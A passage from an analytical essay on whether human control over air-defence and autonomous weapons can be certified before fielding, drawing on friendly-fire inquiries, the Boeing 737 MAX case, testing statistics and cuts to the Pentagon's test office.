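Patriot is a ground-based system that fires at ballistic missiles and aircraft. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, its job was to stop Iraqi ballistic missiles, and crews could also fire in self-defence at anti-radiation missiles, which home in on a radar's transmissions. On the night of 22 March, a battery in Kuwait fired at a target that its display showed as an anti-radiation missile flying directly at it. The target was a Royal Air Force Tornado returning to base, and both men aboard died.

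The Patriot crew had followed its rules of engagement. The British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) lists eight contributory factors, which a board of inquiry identified in several areas.

One was in the software, which recognised anti-radiation missiles by their flight profile and other characteristics, including the lack of an IFF reply. Its programmers had made the criteria broad enough to cover the many such missiles available around the world, and the Tornado matched them when it began its descent. The board thought the programmers should have used much tighter criteria, based on the weapons Iraq was known to have.

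The crew had about a minute to decide. The US Army had fully trained them, but had taught them to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, with little practice at recognising false alarms. The board thought that if the crew had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed.

Factors outside the battery's equipment and training also contributed. Its communications equipment had not yet arrived from the United States, so the crew depended on a radio relay through a neighbouring battery and had a less complete picture of the airspace. Nobody had loaded the codes for a simple IFF mode that every coalition aircraft used. The battery could still query the Tornado through the encrypted mode, and a reply would have prevented the shot, but the Tornado's IFF had a fault, most likely a loss of power that the cockpit instruments didn't show.

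Ivor Caplin, the British defence minister who reported the findings to Parliament, concluded that no single cause was to blame (Caplin, 2004). A defender of certification can still point out that most of the causes could have been inspected before the war. An authority could have read the classification criteria, the training syllabus and the wiring diagram for the Tornado's cockpit warning. But it could not have known that an aircraft whose IFF had failed would fly towards a battery that lacked its communications equipment that night.

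In April, a Patriot battery shot down an American F/A-18 that the system had classified as a ballistic missile, killing the pilot. In a third incident, an American pilot fired on a Patriot battery after mistaking it for an enemy one. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US Secretary of Defense, examined all three incidents and published a short summary. It found that there was often too little data to establish exact causes, so less is known about the F/A-18 than about the Tornado.

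The Board judged that Patriot's way of operating did not suit the war in Iraq. The operating protocol was largely automatic, and the Army had trained operators to trust the software, as they would need to under heavy missile attack. But Iraq fired only nine ballistic missiles at the areas Patriot was defending, while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties.

A simple calculation shows why that ratio matters. Suppose the system recognises every real missile and mistakes a fraction f of friendly sorties for missiles. If there are S sorties and M missiles, the share of missile alarms that are really friendly aircraft is

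fS / (fS + M)

At an error rate of one sortie in 10,000, assumed here for illustration, the system would raise about four false alarms in 41,000 sorties.

| Enemy missiles | False alarms | Share of alarms that are friendly aircraft |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | 4.1 | 31% |
| 90 | 4.1 | 4.4% |
| 900 | 4.1 | 0.5% |

An operator facing 900 missiles would be right to trust almost every alarm, but an operator facing nine, using the same software with the same error rate, should doubt roughly one in three. A laboratory could measure and certify f before the war, but it could not certify how far a crew should trust an alarm, because that also depends on S and M, which are set by the context of use.

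But planners knew they would fly a great many sorties, and intelligence staff could estimate how many missiles Iraq had, so the right level of trust was roughly predictable and the Army could have trained crews accordingly. The calculation also assumes a constant error rate, which is too generous because the chance of a mistake depends on how aircraft descend, where the batteries are and whether IFF works.

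The Board found that the encrypted mode of IFF performed very poorly in Iraq and wrote that this was "not exactly a surprise", because many training exercises had shown the same thing. Its members were puzzled that nobody had pushed through a proper fix. Despite the evidence from those exercises, the responsible authorities had left the weapon and the aircraft in service together.

In *Patriot Wars* (2017), John Hawley, an engineering psychologist who worked on Patriot for the US Army, argued that automation had turned operators into supervisors, while the Army had gone on training them mostly in routine drills. Supervising an automatic system takes more expertise than operating a manual one, because the supervisor has to understand when the machine is likely to be wrong. Hawley thought the crews trusted Patriot without question largely because the Army had not warned them about its weaknesses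 or taught them to look for any. His account agrees with the board of inquiry's finding about training and with Bainbridge's argument about automation.

Hawley's analysis also makes it harder to say that the crew "failed". The men who fired at the Tornado controlled the shot, but their screen showed a wrong classification, their training gave them no reason to doubt it, and their missing equipment left them with few ways to check it. An authority that had tested only whether the crew could stop a launch within a minute would have passed them.

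### Ukraine International Airlines Flight 752

On 8 January 2020, an air-defence unit of Iran's Revolutionary Guards fired two missiles at a Boeing 737 that had just taken off from Tehran for Kyiv, killing all 176 people aboard. A few hours earlier, Iran had fired ballistic missiles at bases in Iraq that housed American troops. Iranian officials denied for three days that a missile had brought down the plane, then admitted it.

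Iran's civil aviation investigators wrote in their final report, published in March 2021, that the crew had moved the launcher and then failed to realign it with north, so every bearing it displayed was wrong by more than 100 degrees. An airliner climbing away from the airport appeared to be approaching Tehran from another direction. The operator tried to report the target to his command, but the message did not get through, and he fired without the permission his procedures required.

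A forensic team appointed by the Canadian government, many of whose citizens had been on board, published its findings in June 2021. It found no evidence that anyone had planned the shoot-down. But it objected that Iran had blamed mistakes by a low-ranking crew without producing enough evidence, and had passed over the decisions of senior officials, who had put air-defence units on high alert, failed to supervise them properly and left the airspace open to airliners. The team could not examine the launcher or interview the crew, so it was easier for it to challenge Iran's account than to establish what had happened.

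If the Iranian account is right, this shoot-down would have been the easiest of the four to prevent through certification. A designer could make a launcher refuse to fire until the crew had aligned it, and an inspector could confirm this in an afternoon. It is harder to certify that operators will get permission before firing. The rule existed, and Iran says the operator broke it. An electronic lock could enforce the rule, but the unit would then be unable to fire whenever an enemy jammed its communications.

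If the Canadian team is right, the misalignment matters less. Commanders who expected an American attack had put a nervous operator with an unreliable link near a busy airport. No certificate for the launcher and its crew would have covered the decision to let airliners take off, because the people who made that decision were not part of the configuration.

### The *Gettysburg* and the Super Hornets

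Just before midnight GMT on 21 December 2024, the *Gettysburg*, an Aegis cruiser like the *Vincennes*, fired two missiles at two F/A-18 Super Hornets that were returning to the aircraft carrier *Harry S. Truman*. The first missile destroyed one jet after its two crew members ejected. The second passed one or two plane lengths behind the other jet. The ship had misidentified the jets as anti-ship cruise missiles like those Yemen's Houthi forces had been firing at the Navy.

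The *Gettysburg* was in charge of air defence for the carrier's strike group. U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025) attributes the shoot-down to too little integrated training between the cruiser and the group, poor cohesion across the group, and a lack of "forceful backup" on board, meaning that nobody challenged a mistake firmly enough. Press accounts of the 152-page investigation give more detail about the equipment.

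According to Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025), important systems had been failing for weeks. Link 16, the network through which ships and aircraft share tracks, had regular outages and was down for about three hours that evening. IFF had repeated faults that the strike group had largely left unaddressed. When the Houthis responded to an American strike sooner than expected, commanders reassigned some of the strike aircraft to defend the ships, which surprised the cruiser's captain. Some radio messages went unacknowledged as the jets returned. People on the *Gettysburg* believed all friendly aircraft had landed, and their system labelled the two Super Hornets "unknown".

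Investigators named the "expectation and false belief" that Link 16 and IFF were working properly as a cause. The crew of the invented battery could be misled in the same way. Others in the strike group had information that contradicted what the ship's crew believed. At 11:25, the group's lawyer noticed friendly markings on what others had identified as a cruise missile. Somebody called "Stop shooting at us" over a voice circuit, but the officer on watch for the group gave no order to cease fire for almost five minutes.

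The crew also had little chance to learn how the group worked. The *Gettysburg* and the *Truman* spent nearly 60% of their time at sea apart, and one official complained that the group had trained together at sea for only two days, rushing from one item to the next. The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* adds that the cruiser had left the carrier and returned to the Red Sea only three days before the shoot-down. A crew can pass every test of its own skills and its ship's systems and still be unfamiliar with the aircraft it has to recognise.

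The investigators nevertheless found that the captain's decision to fire was neither "reasonable" nor "prudent" given the information he had, according to Breaking Defense's *Navy blames crew, training for losing F-18s, other mishaps from Truman CSG* (2025), and the Navy removed him from command. Fogarty had judged that Rogers, who killed 290 people, acted prudently on the information available to him. Both judgements may be fair, since Rogers was in a gun battle and received false reports from people he trusted. But together they show that investigators don't excuse a captain just because he had a wrong picture of the situation. They ask how he came to have it and whether he should have doubted it.

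Vice Admiral George Wikoff, the fleet commander, also criticised himself, writing that he had "failed to effectively assess the total risk accumulated" in the strike group when he considered its equipment and proficiency in that combat environment. His admission is the strongest support in the four cases for looking at the whole configuration. Weak links, IFF faults and limited joint training might each have been tolerable alone, but together they left the cruiser with few ways of telling a returning jet from a missile. Wikoff could see all of these problems but did not consider them together.

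### Which certificate could have covered what

Each case had several causes, which can be grouped fairly well by the kind of certificate that might have covered them. The table uses the investigators' findings without reassessing them. For Flight 752, it follows the Iranian account except where it notes the Canadian objection.

| Case | Certificate of the equipment | Certificate of crew or configuration | Neither |
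|---|---|---|---|
| *Vincennes*, 1988 | IFF panel that did not follow the selected track; no altitude on the large screens | Reorganised air-defence team with a less experienced officer at a key post | Captain's attention split between gunboats and aircraft; fight under an air route |
| Patriot and the Tornado, 2003 | Broad criteria for missiles; Tornado's missing cockpit warning | Training that left out false alarms; battery without its communications equipment | Faulty aircraft meeting that battery on that night |
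| Flight 752, 2020 | Launcher that could fire while misaligned | Drill for realigning after a move; rule on permission to fire | Airspace left open, as the Canadian team stressed |
| *Gettysburg*, 2024 | Reliability of Link 16 and IFF | Joint training with the carrier's aircraft | Change of plan that evening; captain's decision to fire |

The F/A-18 lost in 2003 is missing from the table because the public summary doesn't establish its causes well enough to sort them.

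Most entries in the first two columns describe things that somebody could have examined weeks or months in advance. This counts against the conclusion that nothing about control can be known before a weapon is used. The third column lists coincidences, commanders' decisions and one person's judgement under pressure. An authority could have anticipated some of these in general terms, for example by requiring trials in which a captain fights boats and aircraft at once, but it could not have predicted what a particular captain would do.

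Of the four things needed to control a weapon, the crews most consistently lacked accurate information. They generally had the means to hold fire, and the captains of the two cruisers also had the authority, though time was short on the *Vincennes* and in the Patriot battery. Rogers believed that an airliner was an F-14, the Patriot crew that a Tornado was a missile, and the crew of the *Gettysburg* that their own aircraft had already landed. This complicates certification. An authority can easily test a stop button or time a decision, but the accuracy of a crew's picture of the sky depends on other units, other countries' aircraft and equipment that may have failed that day.

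The machines therefore mattered most for what they led their crews to believe. On the *Vincennes*, Aegis showed the right altitude, but on a small read-out while the captain was looking at a large screen. Patriot prominently displayed a wrong classification to people trained to trust it. In both cases, testing the equipment alone would not have shown how much weight the crew would give to what they saw or heard. A trial with real crews might have shown this, provided that the testers included a false alarm.

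To make any difference, certification would also have needed an authority able and willing to withdraw its approval when evidence of failures emerged. Exercises had shown long before 2003 that IFF performed poorly, and crews in the *Truman* strike group had worked with failing systems for weeks before the *Gettysburg* fired. In both cases people already had much of the evidence that critics of certification often say tests cannot provide, yet the armed forces kept operating.

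### Limits of the evidence

Investigators studied these four cases because they were failures. No inquiry examined the times when a crew checked a track again and held its fire, but the available numbers suggest that these were common. In the month before the *Vincennes* fired, American ships in the Gulf issued 150 challenges to aircraft, two of them to airliners, and the crews' decisions not to shoot are recorded only in that total. Patriot crews in Iraq engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened their areas, with eight confirmed successes and one probable, and none of the missiles caused any damage. The two friendly aircraft lost in 41,000 sorties amount to about one in 20,000, though not every sortie passed within range of a battery.

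Without a count of correct decisions, nobody can say whether, or how often, crews make control safer. The four cases are also not evidence that people are the weak part of such systems, because an inquiry into a shoot-down will always find people who could have stopped it, and crews who prevented a machine's error left little trace.

Hindsight affects the findings as well. Fogarty's team knew that the aircraft was an airliner when they replayed the tapes, which makes every ambiguous reading look like a missed clue. The table above has the same weakness, because it is much easier to name a test that would have caught a known fault than to choose the right tests in advance. A ministry with a limited budget would have had to pick the false IFF reply or the missing cockpit warning out of thousands of possible problems.

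Most of the investigators also worked for the armed forces they were investigating. Early official accounts have been badly wrong. The *Los Angeles Times* article "Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate" compared Crowe's first statement with Fogarty's findings and found errors about the airliner's speed, altitude and flight path, all of which made it look more like a warplane. Iran's first account of Flight 752 was false. The Navy has blacked out many of the conclusions about the *Gettysburg*, and the full Defense Science Board report on Patriot is classified.

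Even good records have gaps at the points that matter most for judging control. Fogarty's team could reconstruct the actions of many of the *Vincennes*'s console operators to the second, but not what Rogers and his two closest officers had done at their own displays. For that, the team had to rely on the three men's memories, and several others in the same room wrongly remembered the aircraft diving.

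## What can be tested and certified before fielding

The crews in those shoot-downs could have held fire but made the wrong decision. Because of mistakes like these, Mary Cummings, a robotics professor and former US Navy fighter pilot, proposes in *Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (Technology and Society, 2019) that governments demand "meaningful human certification" instead of "meaningful human control".

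### Cummings's proposal

In May 1999, during NATO's air campaign against Yugoslavia, a GPS-guided US Air Force strike hit the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, killing three journalists and injuring more than 20 people. The intended target was a supply warehouse about 500 yards away. The CIA had supplied the wrong coordinates, partly because of faulty maps, and reviewers missed the error.

Five years earlier, American F-15 fighters enforcing a no-fly zone over northern Iraq had shot down two US Army Black Hawk helicopters, killing all 26 people aboard. The fighter pilots mistook them for Iraqi Hind helicopters. Someone on the radar plane watching the zone had cleared the Black Hawks to enter, but the controller on the same plane who was talking to the fighters didn't know. One investigation counted 130 human errors that helped cause the shootdown.

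The two cases differ in how much the attackers could know beforehand. The warehouse was a fixed target, and staff usually plan such attacks days or weeks ahead. The helicopters were moving, and the pilots knew nothing about them. Cummings argues that human control at the moment of firing is weak in both situations. A pilot facing a possible threat has little time, and research shows that warfighters under time pressure tend to skip relevant information. People are often too slow to respond to incoming rockets, since even a fully attentive person needs about half a second to see a problem and act.

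A pilot who bombs a fixed target, like the F-16 pilot in Ekelhof's account, has more time but decides less, because others have already chosen and approved the target. The pilot can call off the attack, for example on seeing civilians, but is also flying the aircraft and watching for missiles. Cummings concludes that people have the most meaningful control when they decide beforehand which targets to attack and under what conditions.

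She would have people certify both the target and the weapon's design. A senior decision-maker would certify that the target is legitimate, along with the conditions that make it so. The design would have to identify and engage that target with better odds than a human. She thinks the Tomahawk cruise missile already meets this standard against fixed, well-mapped targets. For moving or unexpected targets, a weapon would have to be proven significantly better than people in similar circumstances, both at identifying targets and at following the rules of engagement as events change. In 2019 she thought that no weapon relying on machine learning could meet this requirement, because image-recognition software could misidentify a school bus lying on its side, and engineers could not predict when it would make such mistakes. If a weapon ever did meet it, she thinks commanders would be obliged to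 use it.

Certifying a target, in her sense, is a decision about a particular attack, so it is more like permission for a mission than a certificate issued before a weapon enters service. Only her second layer is certification before service. For the invented battery, that would mean asking whether the software can tell an airliner from a missile more reliably than the operator can in 6 seconds. If it can, the operator's vetoes might do more harm than good.

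Cummings is right that a person can be nominally in charge without controlling anything. At 8 tracks a minute, the operator of the hypothetical battery finishes more than half her checks too late. But this shows only that people need time to exercise control, and designers can sometimes give them more. The captain of the *Sides*, who was not in a gun battle, correctly decided that the airliner was no threat.

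### Objections to certifying the weapon instead

Cummings would require both manufacturers and the armed forces that buy their weapons to certify them, and would end American manufacturers' legal protection from liability for battlefield accidents. Both groups want the weapon in service, so neither is an impartial judge. Liability would give manufacturers a reason to be careful, but it only takes effect after someone has been hurt. Outside testers have a different problem. *Towards Multi-Fidelity Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning-Based Systems* (2024) explains that many methods for testing machine learning don't suit military purchasing, because one organisation develops the system and another tests it.

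The standard is also unsettled. Cummings refers to international standards that nobody had yet determined, and "better than a human" is hard to measure. Testers would have to decide whether to compare the weapon with a rested crew in a simulator or with a crew like Rogers's, in the middle of a fight. If the rested crew misidentified 2% of aircraft and the weapon 1%, testers would need about 2,300 trials of each to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. Even then, a weapon that makes half as many mistakes as a crew could kill more people if it makes nearly all of them on airliners.

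The most basic objection is that supporters of human control asked for control over individual attacks, not for accuracy. Amoroso and Tamburrini's *Toward a Normative Model of Meaningful Human Control over Weapons Systems* traces the campaign to a demand for such control as a requirement of international law. A weapon that identifies its targets correctly 999 times in 1,000, without anyone considering the individual attacks, does not meet any part of that demand. Amoroso and Tamburrini's 2019 paper for the International Committee for Robot Arms Control treats training and design as part of the quality of human involvement, but reserves certain control privileges for human operators. On their view, a certificate could support human control but could not replace it.

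Cummings has an answer for people who want human control because humans catch mistakes, since they should be willing to give it up if a weapon makes fewer mistakes without it. But no error rate will persuade people who think a person ought to decide whenever force may kill. Her proposal also has a practical gap. Someone must be able to stop even an accurate weapon, which could correctly identify an enemy launcher an hour after a ceasefire. Cummings wants weapons that adapt to changing conditions, but testing target recognition does not show that a commander can call one back.

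Her complaint that the phrase is vague has wider support. *A Meaningful Floor for Meaningful Human Control* describes the principle as immensely popular among states that don't agree on its meaning. But this vagueness justifies defining the requirement more exactly, not certifying something else.

### Machine, interface, operator and crew

An authority that wants to certify the ability to control a weapon can examine the machine, its interface and procedures, each operator, or the crew as a unit.

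Evidence about the machine comes from engineering analysis and from tests on data. Under *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024), which covers the US Department of Defense's operational testing of weapons that use artificial intelligence, testers should keep a set of examples that the developers never see. The set shares nothing with the training data and includes unfamiliar conditions and faulty inputs. Testers then evaluate the software again inside the weapon, because compressing it to fit the hardware can change how it behaves. For the invented battery, they would also confirm that the veto reaches the launcher every time. These tests are the easiest to repeat but the least informative about people. The manual leaves out reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) and generative AI until test procedures for them mature. CNAS (2025) adds that a system's technical measures may not correlate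 with its performance in operations.

Testing the interface and procedures requires people, though not any particular person. Testers have to find out whether typical users read the screen correctly and whether the instructions work at the speed of real events. Such a trial could have caught the misleading IFF panel on the *Vincennes*. Under the manual, testers measure accuracy, response time and workload, and may use physiological assessments of operators. They can also test the invented battery's doctrine by running the same traffic twice, once with an instruction to check every track and once with an instruction to skip hopeless ones.

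An examiner can measure how long an individual operator takes per check and how often she misreads the screen. An operator who averages 6 seconds may take 10 to check an unfamiliar aircraft, and those checks matter most. The examiner therefore needs the spread of her times as well as the average, measured both when she is tired and when she is rested. The results go out of date as her skills fade.

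**The crew.** Each controller in the radar plane over Iraq might have passed an individual test, since the failure lay in what one didn't tell the other. Only an exercise with the whole crew can expose this, using the radios they will have in the field and including some false information. Even the hypothetical battery has a crew, because its one operator depends on an officer who sets the rules of engagement and on neighbouring units that report friendly flights. A crew certificate covers the most but goes out of date the fastest, because it no longer describes the crew that was tested once people leave or swap posts, as Rogers's officers did before the *Vincennes* sailed into combat.

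### Measuring the human side

The Human Factors and Ergonomics Society, an American professional body, published a standard for judging how far the human side of a system has matured. ANSI/HFES 400-2021 defines nine Human Readiness Levels, modelled on NASA's Technology Readiness Levels for hardware. At levels 1 to 3, researchers establish what people will have to do and turn that into requirements. At levels 4 to 6, they test parts of the task, then prototypes, and finally a mature design in a realistic simulator or the real environment. Level 7 requires tests with representative users in the operational environment, and level 8 requires the same tests with the finished system, followed by approval. A system reaches level 9 after people have used it successfully in operations, with systematic monitoring of their performance.

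Suppose the invented battery's engineers had measured the 6-second check with volunteers at a desktop mock-up. The radar and launcher could be ready for production while the human side was still at level 4 or 5. By comparing the two ratings, a ministry would see that it was about to buy a weapon whose operator nobody had properly tested.

The levels describe how thorough the work has been, so a high level doesn't mean people perform well. Testers could take the battery to level 8, find that the operator is late on 2% of tracks, and get approval from someone who considers that acceptable. The standard also reserves its top level for systems already in use, so it evidently doesn't treat testing before fielding as settling everything.

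Human Readiness Levels cover any task people do with a machine. Van Diggelen, van den Bosch and colleagues at TNO, a Dutch research organisation, present methods specifically for control in *Designing for Meaningful Human Control in Military Human-Machine Teams* (2023). They call a decision moral if it affects human values such as life, safety or privacy, and say that people have meaningful control when they make all such decisions, though a machine may carry out a decision that a person made earlier. Deciding early, which they call prior control, leaves more time to think but provides less information about the situation. Deciding in the moment, which they call realtime control, provides more information but leaves less time. They recommend settling as much as possible in advance and leaving room for late adjustments.

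To evaluate a design in the laboratory, they propose three measures:

- Experienced control is how much control people feel they have, which researchers can find out through questionnaires and interviews.
- Moral ability is whether the decision-maker had enough expertise, time and awareness of the situation to decide well.
- Values evaluation is whether the team's behaviour matched its members' moral values, for example by asking them afterwards whether they found the decisions appropriate.

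The researchers also describe reusable ways of dividing work between people and machines, called team design patterns. In one, a person watches a machine and takes over when a moral question arises. In another, the person settles the moral questions during preparation, and the machine does the rest. The invented battery follows the first pattern, which fails when tracks come too fast for the operator to take over. Under the second, before each shift an officer could mark the local air corridor as an area where the battery never fires without approval. The operator would then have fewer urgent decisions, though an attacker might fly down the corridor.

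Van Diggelen and colleagues tested part of their method with eight soldiers, who walked on a treadmill through a virtual town where a block of flats had exploded. The design had three soldiers working with five unarmed, dog-shaped robots to search for victims or gather intelligence. Several soldiers valued control but didn't want the extra work of approving many of the robots' actions. They also felt less in control when a robot was out of sight, and found it hard to tell friend from foe. In response, the researchers added a limit on communication to the requirements for the next version.

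A simulation with eight people can't show how often anything will happen in the field, but it was enough to find problems before anyone built the system, which was its purpose. I would trust the measure of moral ability more than the measure of how much control people feel they have, because people with a false picture of the situation may feel fully in control. The crew of the *Gettysburg* believed that their identification systems were working. Moral ability requires the accurate picture they lacked. The researchers say that their patterns support control but don't guarantee it.

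### How many trials a certificate needs

Suppose an authority requires that the invented battery fire on fewer than 1% of tracks before the operator has finished her check. Each trial is a separate run in which tracks arrive at a set tempo and testers score one track they chose beforehand. Scoring every track would give more data, but the results would not be independent, because one long queue delays the checks on several tracks in a row.

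If the true failure rate is p, the probability of no failures in n independent trials is (1 − p)^n. A battery that fails exactly 1% of the time has a 5.004% chance of passing 298 trials in a row and a 4.95% chance of passing 299. It therefore takes at least 299 trials without a failure to show a rate below 1% at 95% confidence. A battery with a failure rate of 1% or more would pass such a test at most one time in 20.

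The 299 trials cover one set of conditions. Three crew states, four tempos, three sets of rules of engagement and three environments make 108 combinations, and testing each separately would take 108 × 299 = 32,292 trials. At ten minutes a trial and eight hours a day, one battery would need 673 working days.

Testing is harder still because a battery that meets the requirement can easily fail the test. At 1 track a minute, the battery is late on about 0.5% of tracks, which meets the requirement, but it has only a 20% chance of getting through 299 trials without a failure. Testers who allow one failure need 473 trials. If the authority certifies whichever combinations happen to pass, a battery with a true failure rate of 1% everywhere would pass by luck in about five of the 108. A 1% failure rate is also a lax standard for shooting at aircraft. To show a rate below 1 in 10,000, testers would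 need 29,956 trials without a failure for each combination, or more than three million in all.

Testers can cut these numbers, but only by assuming something about how the conditions are related.

| Approach | Live trials | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Test every combination separately | 32,292 | None about how conditions are related |
| Pool all combinations | 299 | The mix of conditions in the trials matches the mix in use |
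| Cover every pair of conditions | 3,588 | No failure needs three particular conditions at once |
| Test only the worst case | 299 | Testers know which combination is worst |
| Simulate | Enough to validate the simulator | Simulated crews and attacks behave like real ones |

Pooling gives only the average failure rate across all conditions, so it can hide a combination in which the battery always fails. If the battery failed every time in one of the 108 combinations and never in the others, its average failure rate would be 0.93%, which would meet the requirement. Statisticians can pool more cautiously by estimating one effect for each crew state and each tempo and adding them up. This takes far fewer trials than testing each combination separately, but it assumes that fatigue has the same effect at every tempo. That assumption fails for the invented battery, where slowing the check from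 6 to 8 seconds multiplies the odds of a late check by about 15 at 1 track a minute and by between 5 and 6 at 4 a minute.

Combinatorial testing, one of the techniques that the Department of Defense manual names, uses a small set of combinations that together include every pair of conditions. Here that takes 12 of the 108 combinations. Software testers like the method because a faulty program usually fails the same way every time, so one run per combination may be enough. People vary from run to run, so testers would still need 299 trials of each of the 12 combinations, and would learn nothing directly about the other 96.

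Simulated trials cost almost nothing. The formula for late checks is a simple simulation, and it shows that the battery misses the 1% requirement at any tempo above about 1.35 tracks a minute. If the four tempos are 1, 2, 4 and 8 tracks a minute, testers can drop the top three without running any trials. If one of the crew states is a tired operator who needs 8 seconds per check, they can drop that too, because she is late on 7.4% of tracks even at 1 a minute. That leaves 18 combinations, which need 5,382 trials. But the formula holds only if tracks arrive at random and the checking times are right. A more elaborate simulator depends on more assumptions, which only live trials can confirm.

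Worst-case testing is the most efficient method when testers can be sure which case is worst. Late checks become more common as the tempo rises or the operator slows down, so a pass with a tired operator at the highest permitted tempo would also cover the easier combinations. Rules of engagement cannot be ranked this way, because the rules that best protect airliners may let the most missiles through. The busiest hour is not always the most dangerous either, since operators can lose concentration when nothing happens. A sensible programme would combine these methods, using simulation to find the conditions most likely to cause problems and concentrating live trials on them.

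### The Boeing 737 MAX

Civil aviation has decades of experience with certification, and its best-known recent failure came from an assumption about people. Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed, one flown by Lion Air off Indonesia in October 2018 and one flown by Ethiopian Airlines near Addis Ababa in March 2019, killing 346 people in total. In both accidents, a wrong reading from a single sensor triggered software called MCAS, which repeatedly pushed the aircraft's nose down.

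The US National Transportation Safety Board examined the certification in a September 2019 report. Boeing had considered that MCAS might activate by mistake, but assumed that pilots would recognise the problem and respond immediately by pulling back on the control column, correcting the trim and, if necessary, following a memorised procedure. On that basis it rated the hazard as "major", which is less severe than "hazardous" or "catastrophic".

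Boeing had tested pilots' response in a simulator by making the tail surface move as MCAS would move it. It hadn't simulated the sensor failure that triggered MCAS, so the test pilots had only one problem to handle, without other alerts. On the accident flights, the bad sensor reading also made the control column shake to warn of a stall and set off alerts that the two pilots' speed and altitude readings disagreed. The Board compared the two fatal flights with a Lion Air flight whose crew had safely landed the same aircraft the day before it crashed. The pilots did not respond as Boeing had assumed on any of the three flights.

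A US House committee reported in 2020 that Boeing had assumed pilots would react within four seconds, although one of its own test pilots had taken more than ten in a simulator in 2012. The Federal Aviation Administration, the US regulator, had also delegated much of the approval work to Boeing employees, so this case also raised the question of who certifies.

The regulator grounded the aircraft in March 2019 and let it fly again in November 2020, after Boeing had redesigned the software. MCAS now compares two sensors and shuts off if they disagree too much. It activates only once for each high reading, and pilots can always overcome it by pulling back. Pilots must also train in a simulator before flying the aircraft. In December 2020, Congress passed a law requiring manufacturers to tell the regulator about any system that can change an aircraft's flight path without a command from the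 crew. The Safety Board had also asked for better methods of checking assumptions about how pilots respond, taking account of every alert a failure would set off.

The battery's 6-second check is a similar assumption. Testers who show an operator one clear track in a quiet room may well measure 6 seconds, but a certificate based on that result would be wrong if alarms and radio calls slowed her to 8. The Boeing case doesn't rule out certifying what people will be able to do, since the company could have simulated the whole failure and already had a ten-second result years before the first crash. The redesign made the aircraft safer mostly by requiring less of the pilots, which is often a better remedy than estimating their reactions more accurately.

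### The Pentagon's test office

Before an American weapon goes into full production, the armed forces run operational tests, in which typical users try it under realistic conditions. A separate office in the Pentagon, the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E), oversees these tests and reports on them to the defence secretary and Congress. Congress created the office in 1983 after scandals that included the jamming of M16 rifles in Vietnam and the failures of the Sergeant York anti-aircraft gun. DOT&E is the nearest thing the United States has to an independent source of evidence about how weapons perform with real crews, though it doesn't certify human control. It issued the December 2024 manual on testing autonomous weapons.

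Less than six months later, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the office to shrink to 30 civilians, 15 military personnel and one senior leader, and to end its contractor support within a week. It had previously had 126 civilian posts, 106 of them filled, according to Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026). Hegseth's reasons were that the office had redundant functions and that the cuts would save more than $300 million a year, according to Military Times' *Hegseth cuts Pentagon's testing office in half, appoints new leader* (2025).

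The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported in *Weapon Systems Testing* (June 2026) that the testing office's authorised civilian posts had partly recovered, from 30 in June 2025 to 45 in January 2026. The number of weapons programmes the testing office oversaw fell from 265 in fiscal year 2024 to 173 in 2025. Some had been cancelled or merged, and the office decided that others no longer needed oversight. The remaining staff told the auditors that they had taken on more programmes, including some in fields they didn't know, and that this raised the risk of troops receiving weapons with undocumented shortfalls. They also lost access to test data for about two months when a support contract stopped.

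The auditors described a risk and named no weapon that had reached troops with a fault because of the cuts. The armed services still run their own tests, but they also buy the weapons, and the office was there to check their work. Its reach was already limited on fast-track programmes, which skip many of the usual purchasing steps. Military Times' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026) reported that only 15 of about 110 such programmes were on the office's list in February 2026, and that staff feared the services might use the fast track to avoid operational tests.

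Outsiders can now see less of the office's work too. On 30 July 2026, its director, Amy Henninger, put 25 years of unclassified annual reports behind a login that requires a military access card. The Pentagon said adversaries could use AI to assemble details into profiles of American weaknesses (The Straits Times, *Pentagon removes decades of weapon test reports from public view*, 2026). That concern is reasonable, but US law requires the office to give Congress an unclassified version, and outside experts had used the reports to judge whether weapons worked. In an August letter, Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Donald Norcross asked Hegseth to restore the reports and reverse the cuts (Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren, 2026). They cited a provision in the 2026 defence act that requires him to request enough money for the office to do its job. The Project On Government Oversight,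 a watchdog group, has archived the missing documents (POGO, 2026). At the end of August the originals were still behind the login (Military Times, *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns*, 2026).

Congress may change the office again. The leaders of the two armed services committees were still negotiating the 2027 defence act in late November 2026, according to Defense Daily's *Defense Watch* (2026). The House bill has a section on the office's deputy directors, a rank that the 2025 cuts abolished. Policy Risk's summary of the Senate bill describes a possible new command for robotic and autonomous systems, whose commander would become the main authority for their operational tests. That commander would probably know these weapons better than the smaller office could, but would also have a stake in their success. Democrats take control of both chambers on 3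 January 2027, and according to Greenberg Traurig's *Defense Readout* (2026), Jack Reed, who criticised the 2025 cuts, is in line to chair the Senate committee.

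## Approving a configuration: legal review and re-approval after changes

After a weapon enters service, technicians install updates and replace radios, operators move to other posts, and staff rewrite the instructions. A certificate that covers only the radar and the launcher stays valid through most of these changes, even when one affects whether anyone can stop a shot. One answer to those who doubt certification is to certify the whole configuration and treat a change to any part as a reason to review the approval.

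Approving a configuration treats control as a relation. The authority certifies the people, machine and instructions together, and the certificate holds only under stated conditions for the enemy, the surroundings and the tempo. This works only if the authority can describe the configuration exactly and tell when changes have made it a different one.

### What the record has to hold

An inspector who visits a unit a year after certification has to be able to tell whether it is still the configuration that passed. For the invented battery, she would need a record like this:

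| Item | What the record holds | How somebody would notice a change |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware | Model and condition of the radar, launcher, consoles and radios | Inspections and fault reports |
| Software | Version, and every setting, including the 12-second veto window | The computer compares itself with the approved copy at start-up |
| Interface | Screen layout, alarms, and how the operator vetoes a shot | Comparison with pictures of the approved screens |
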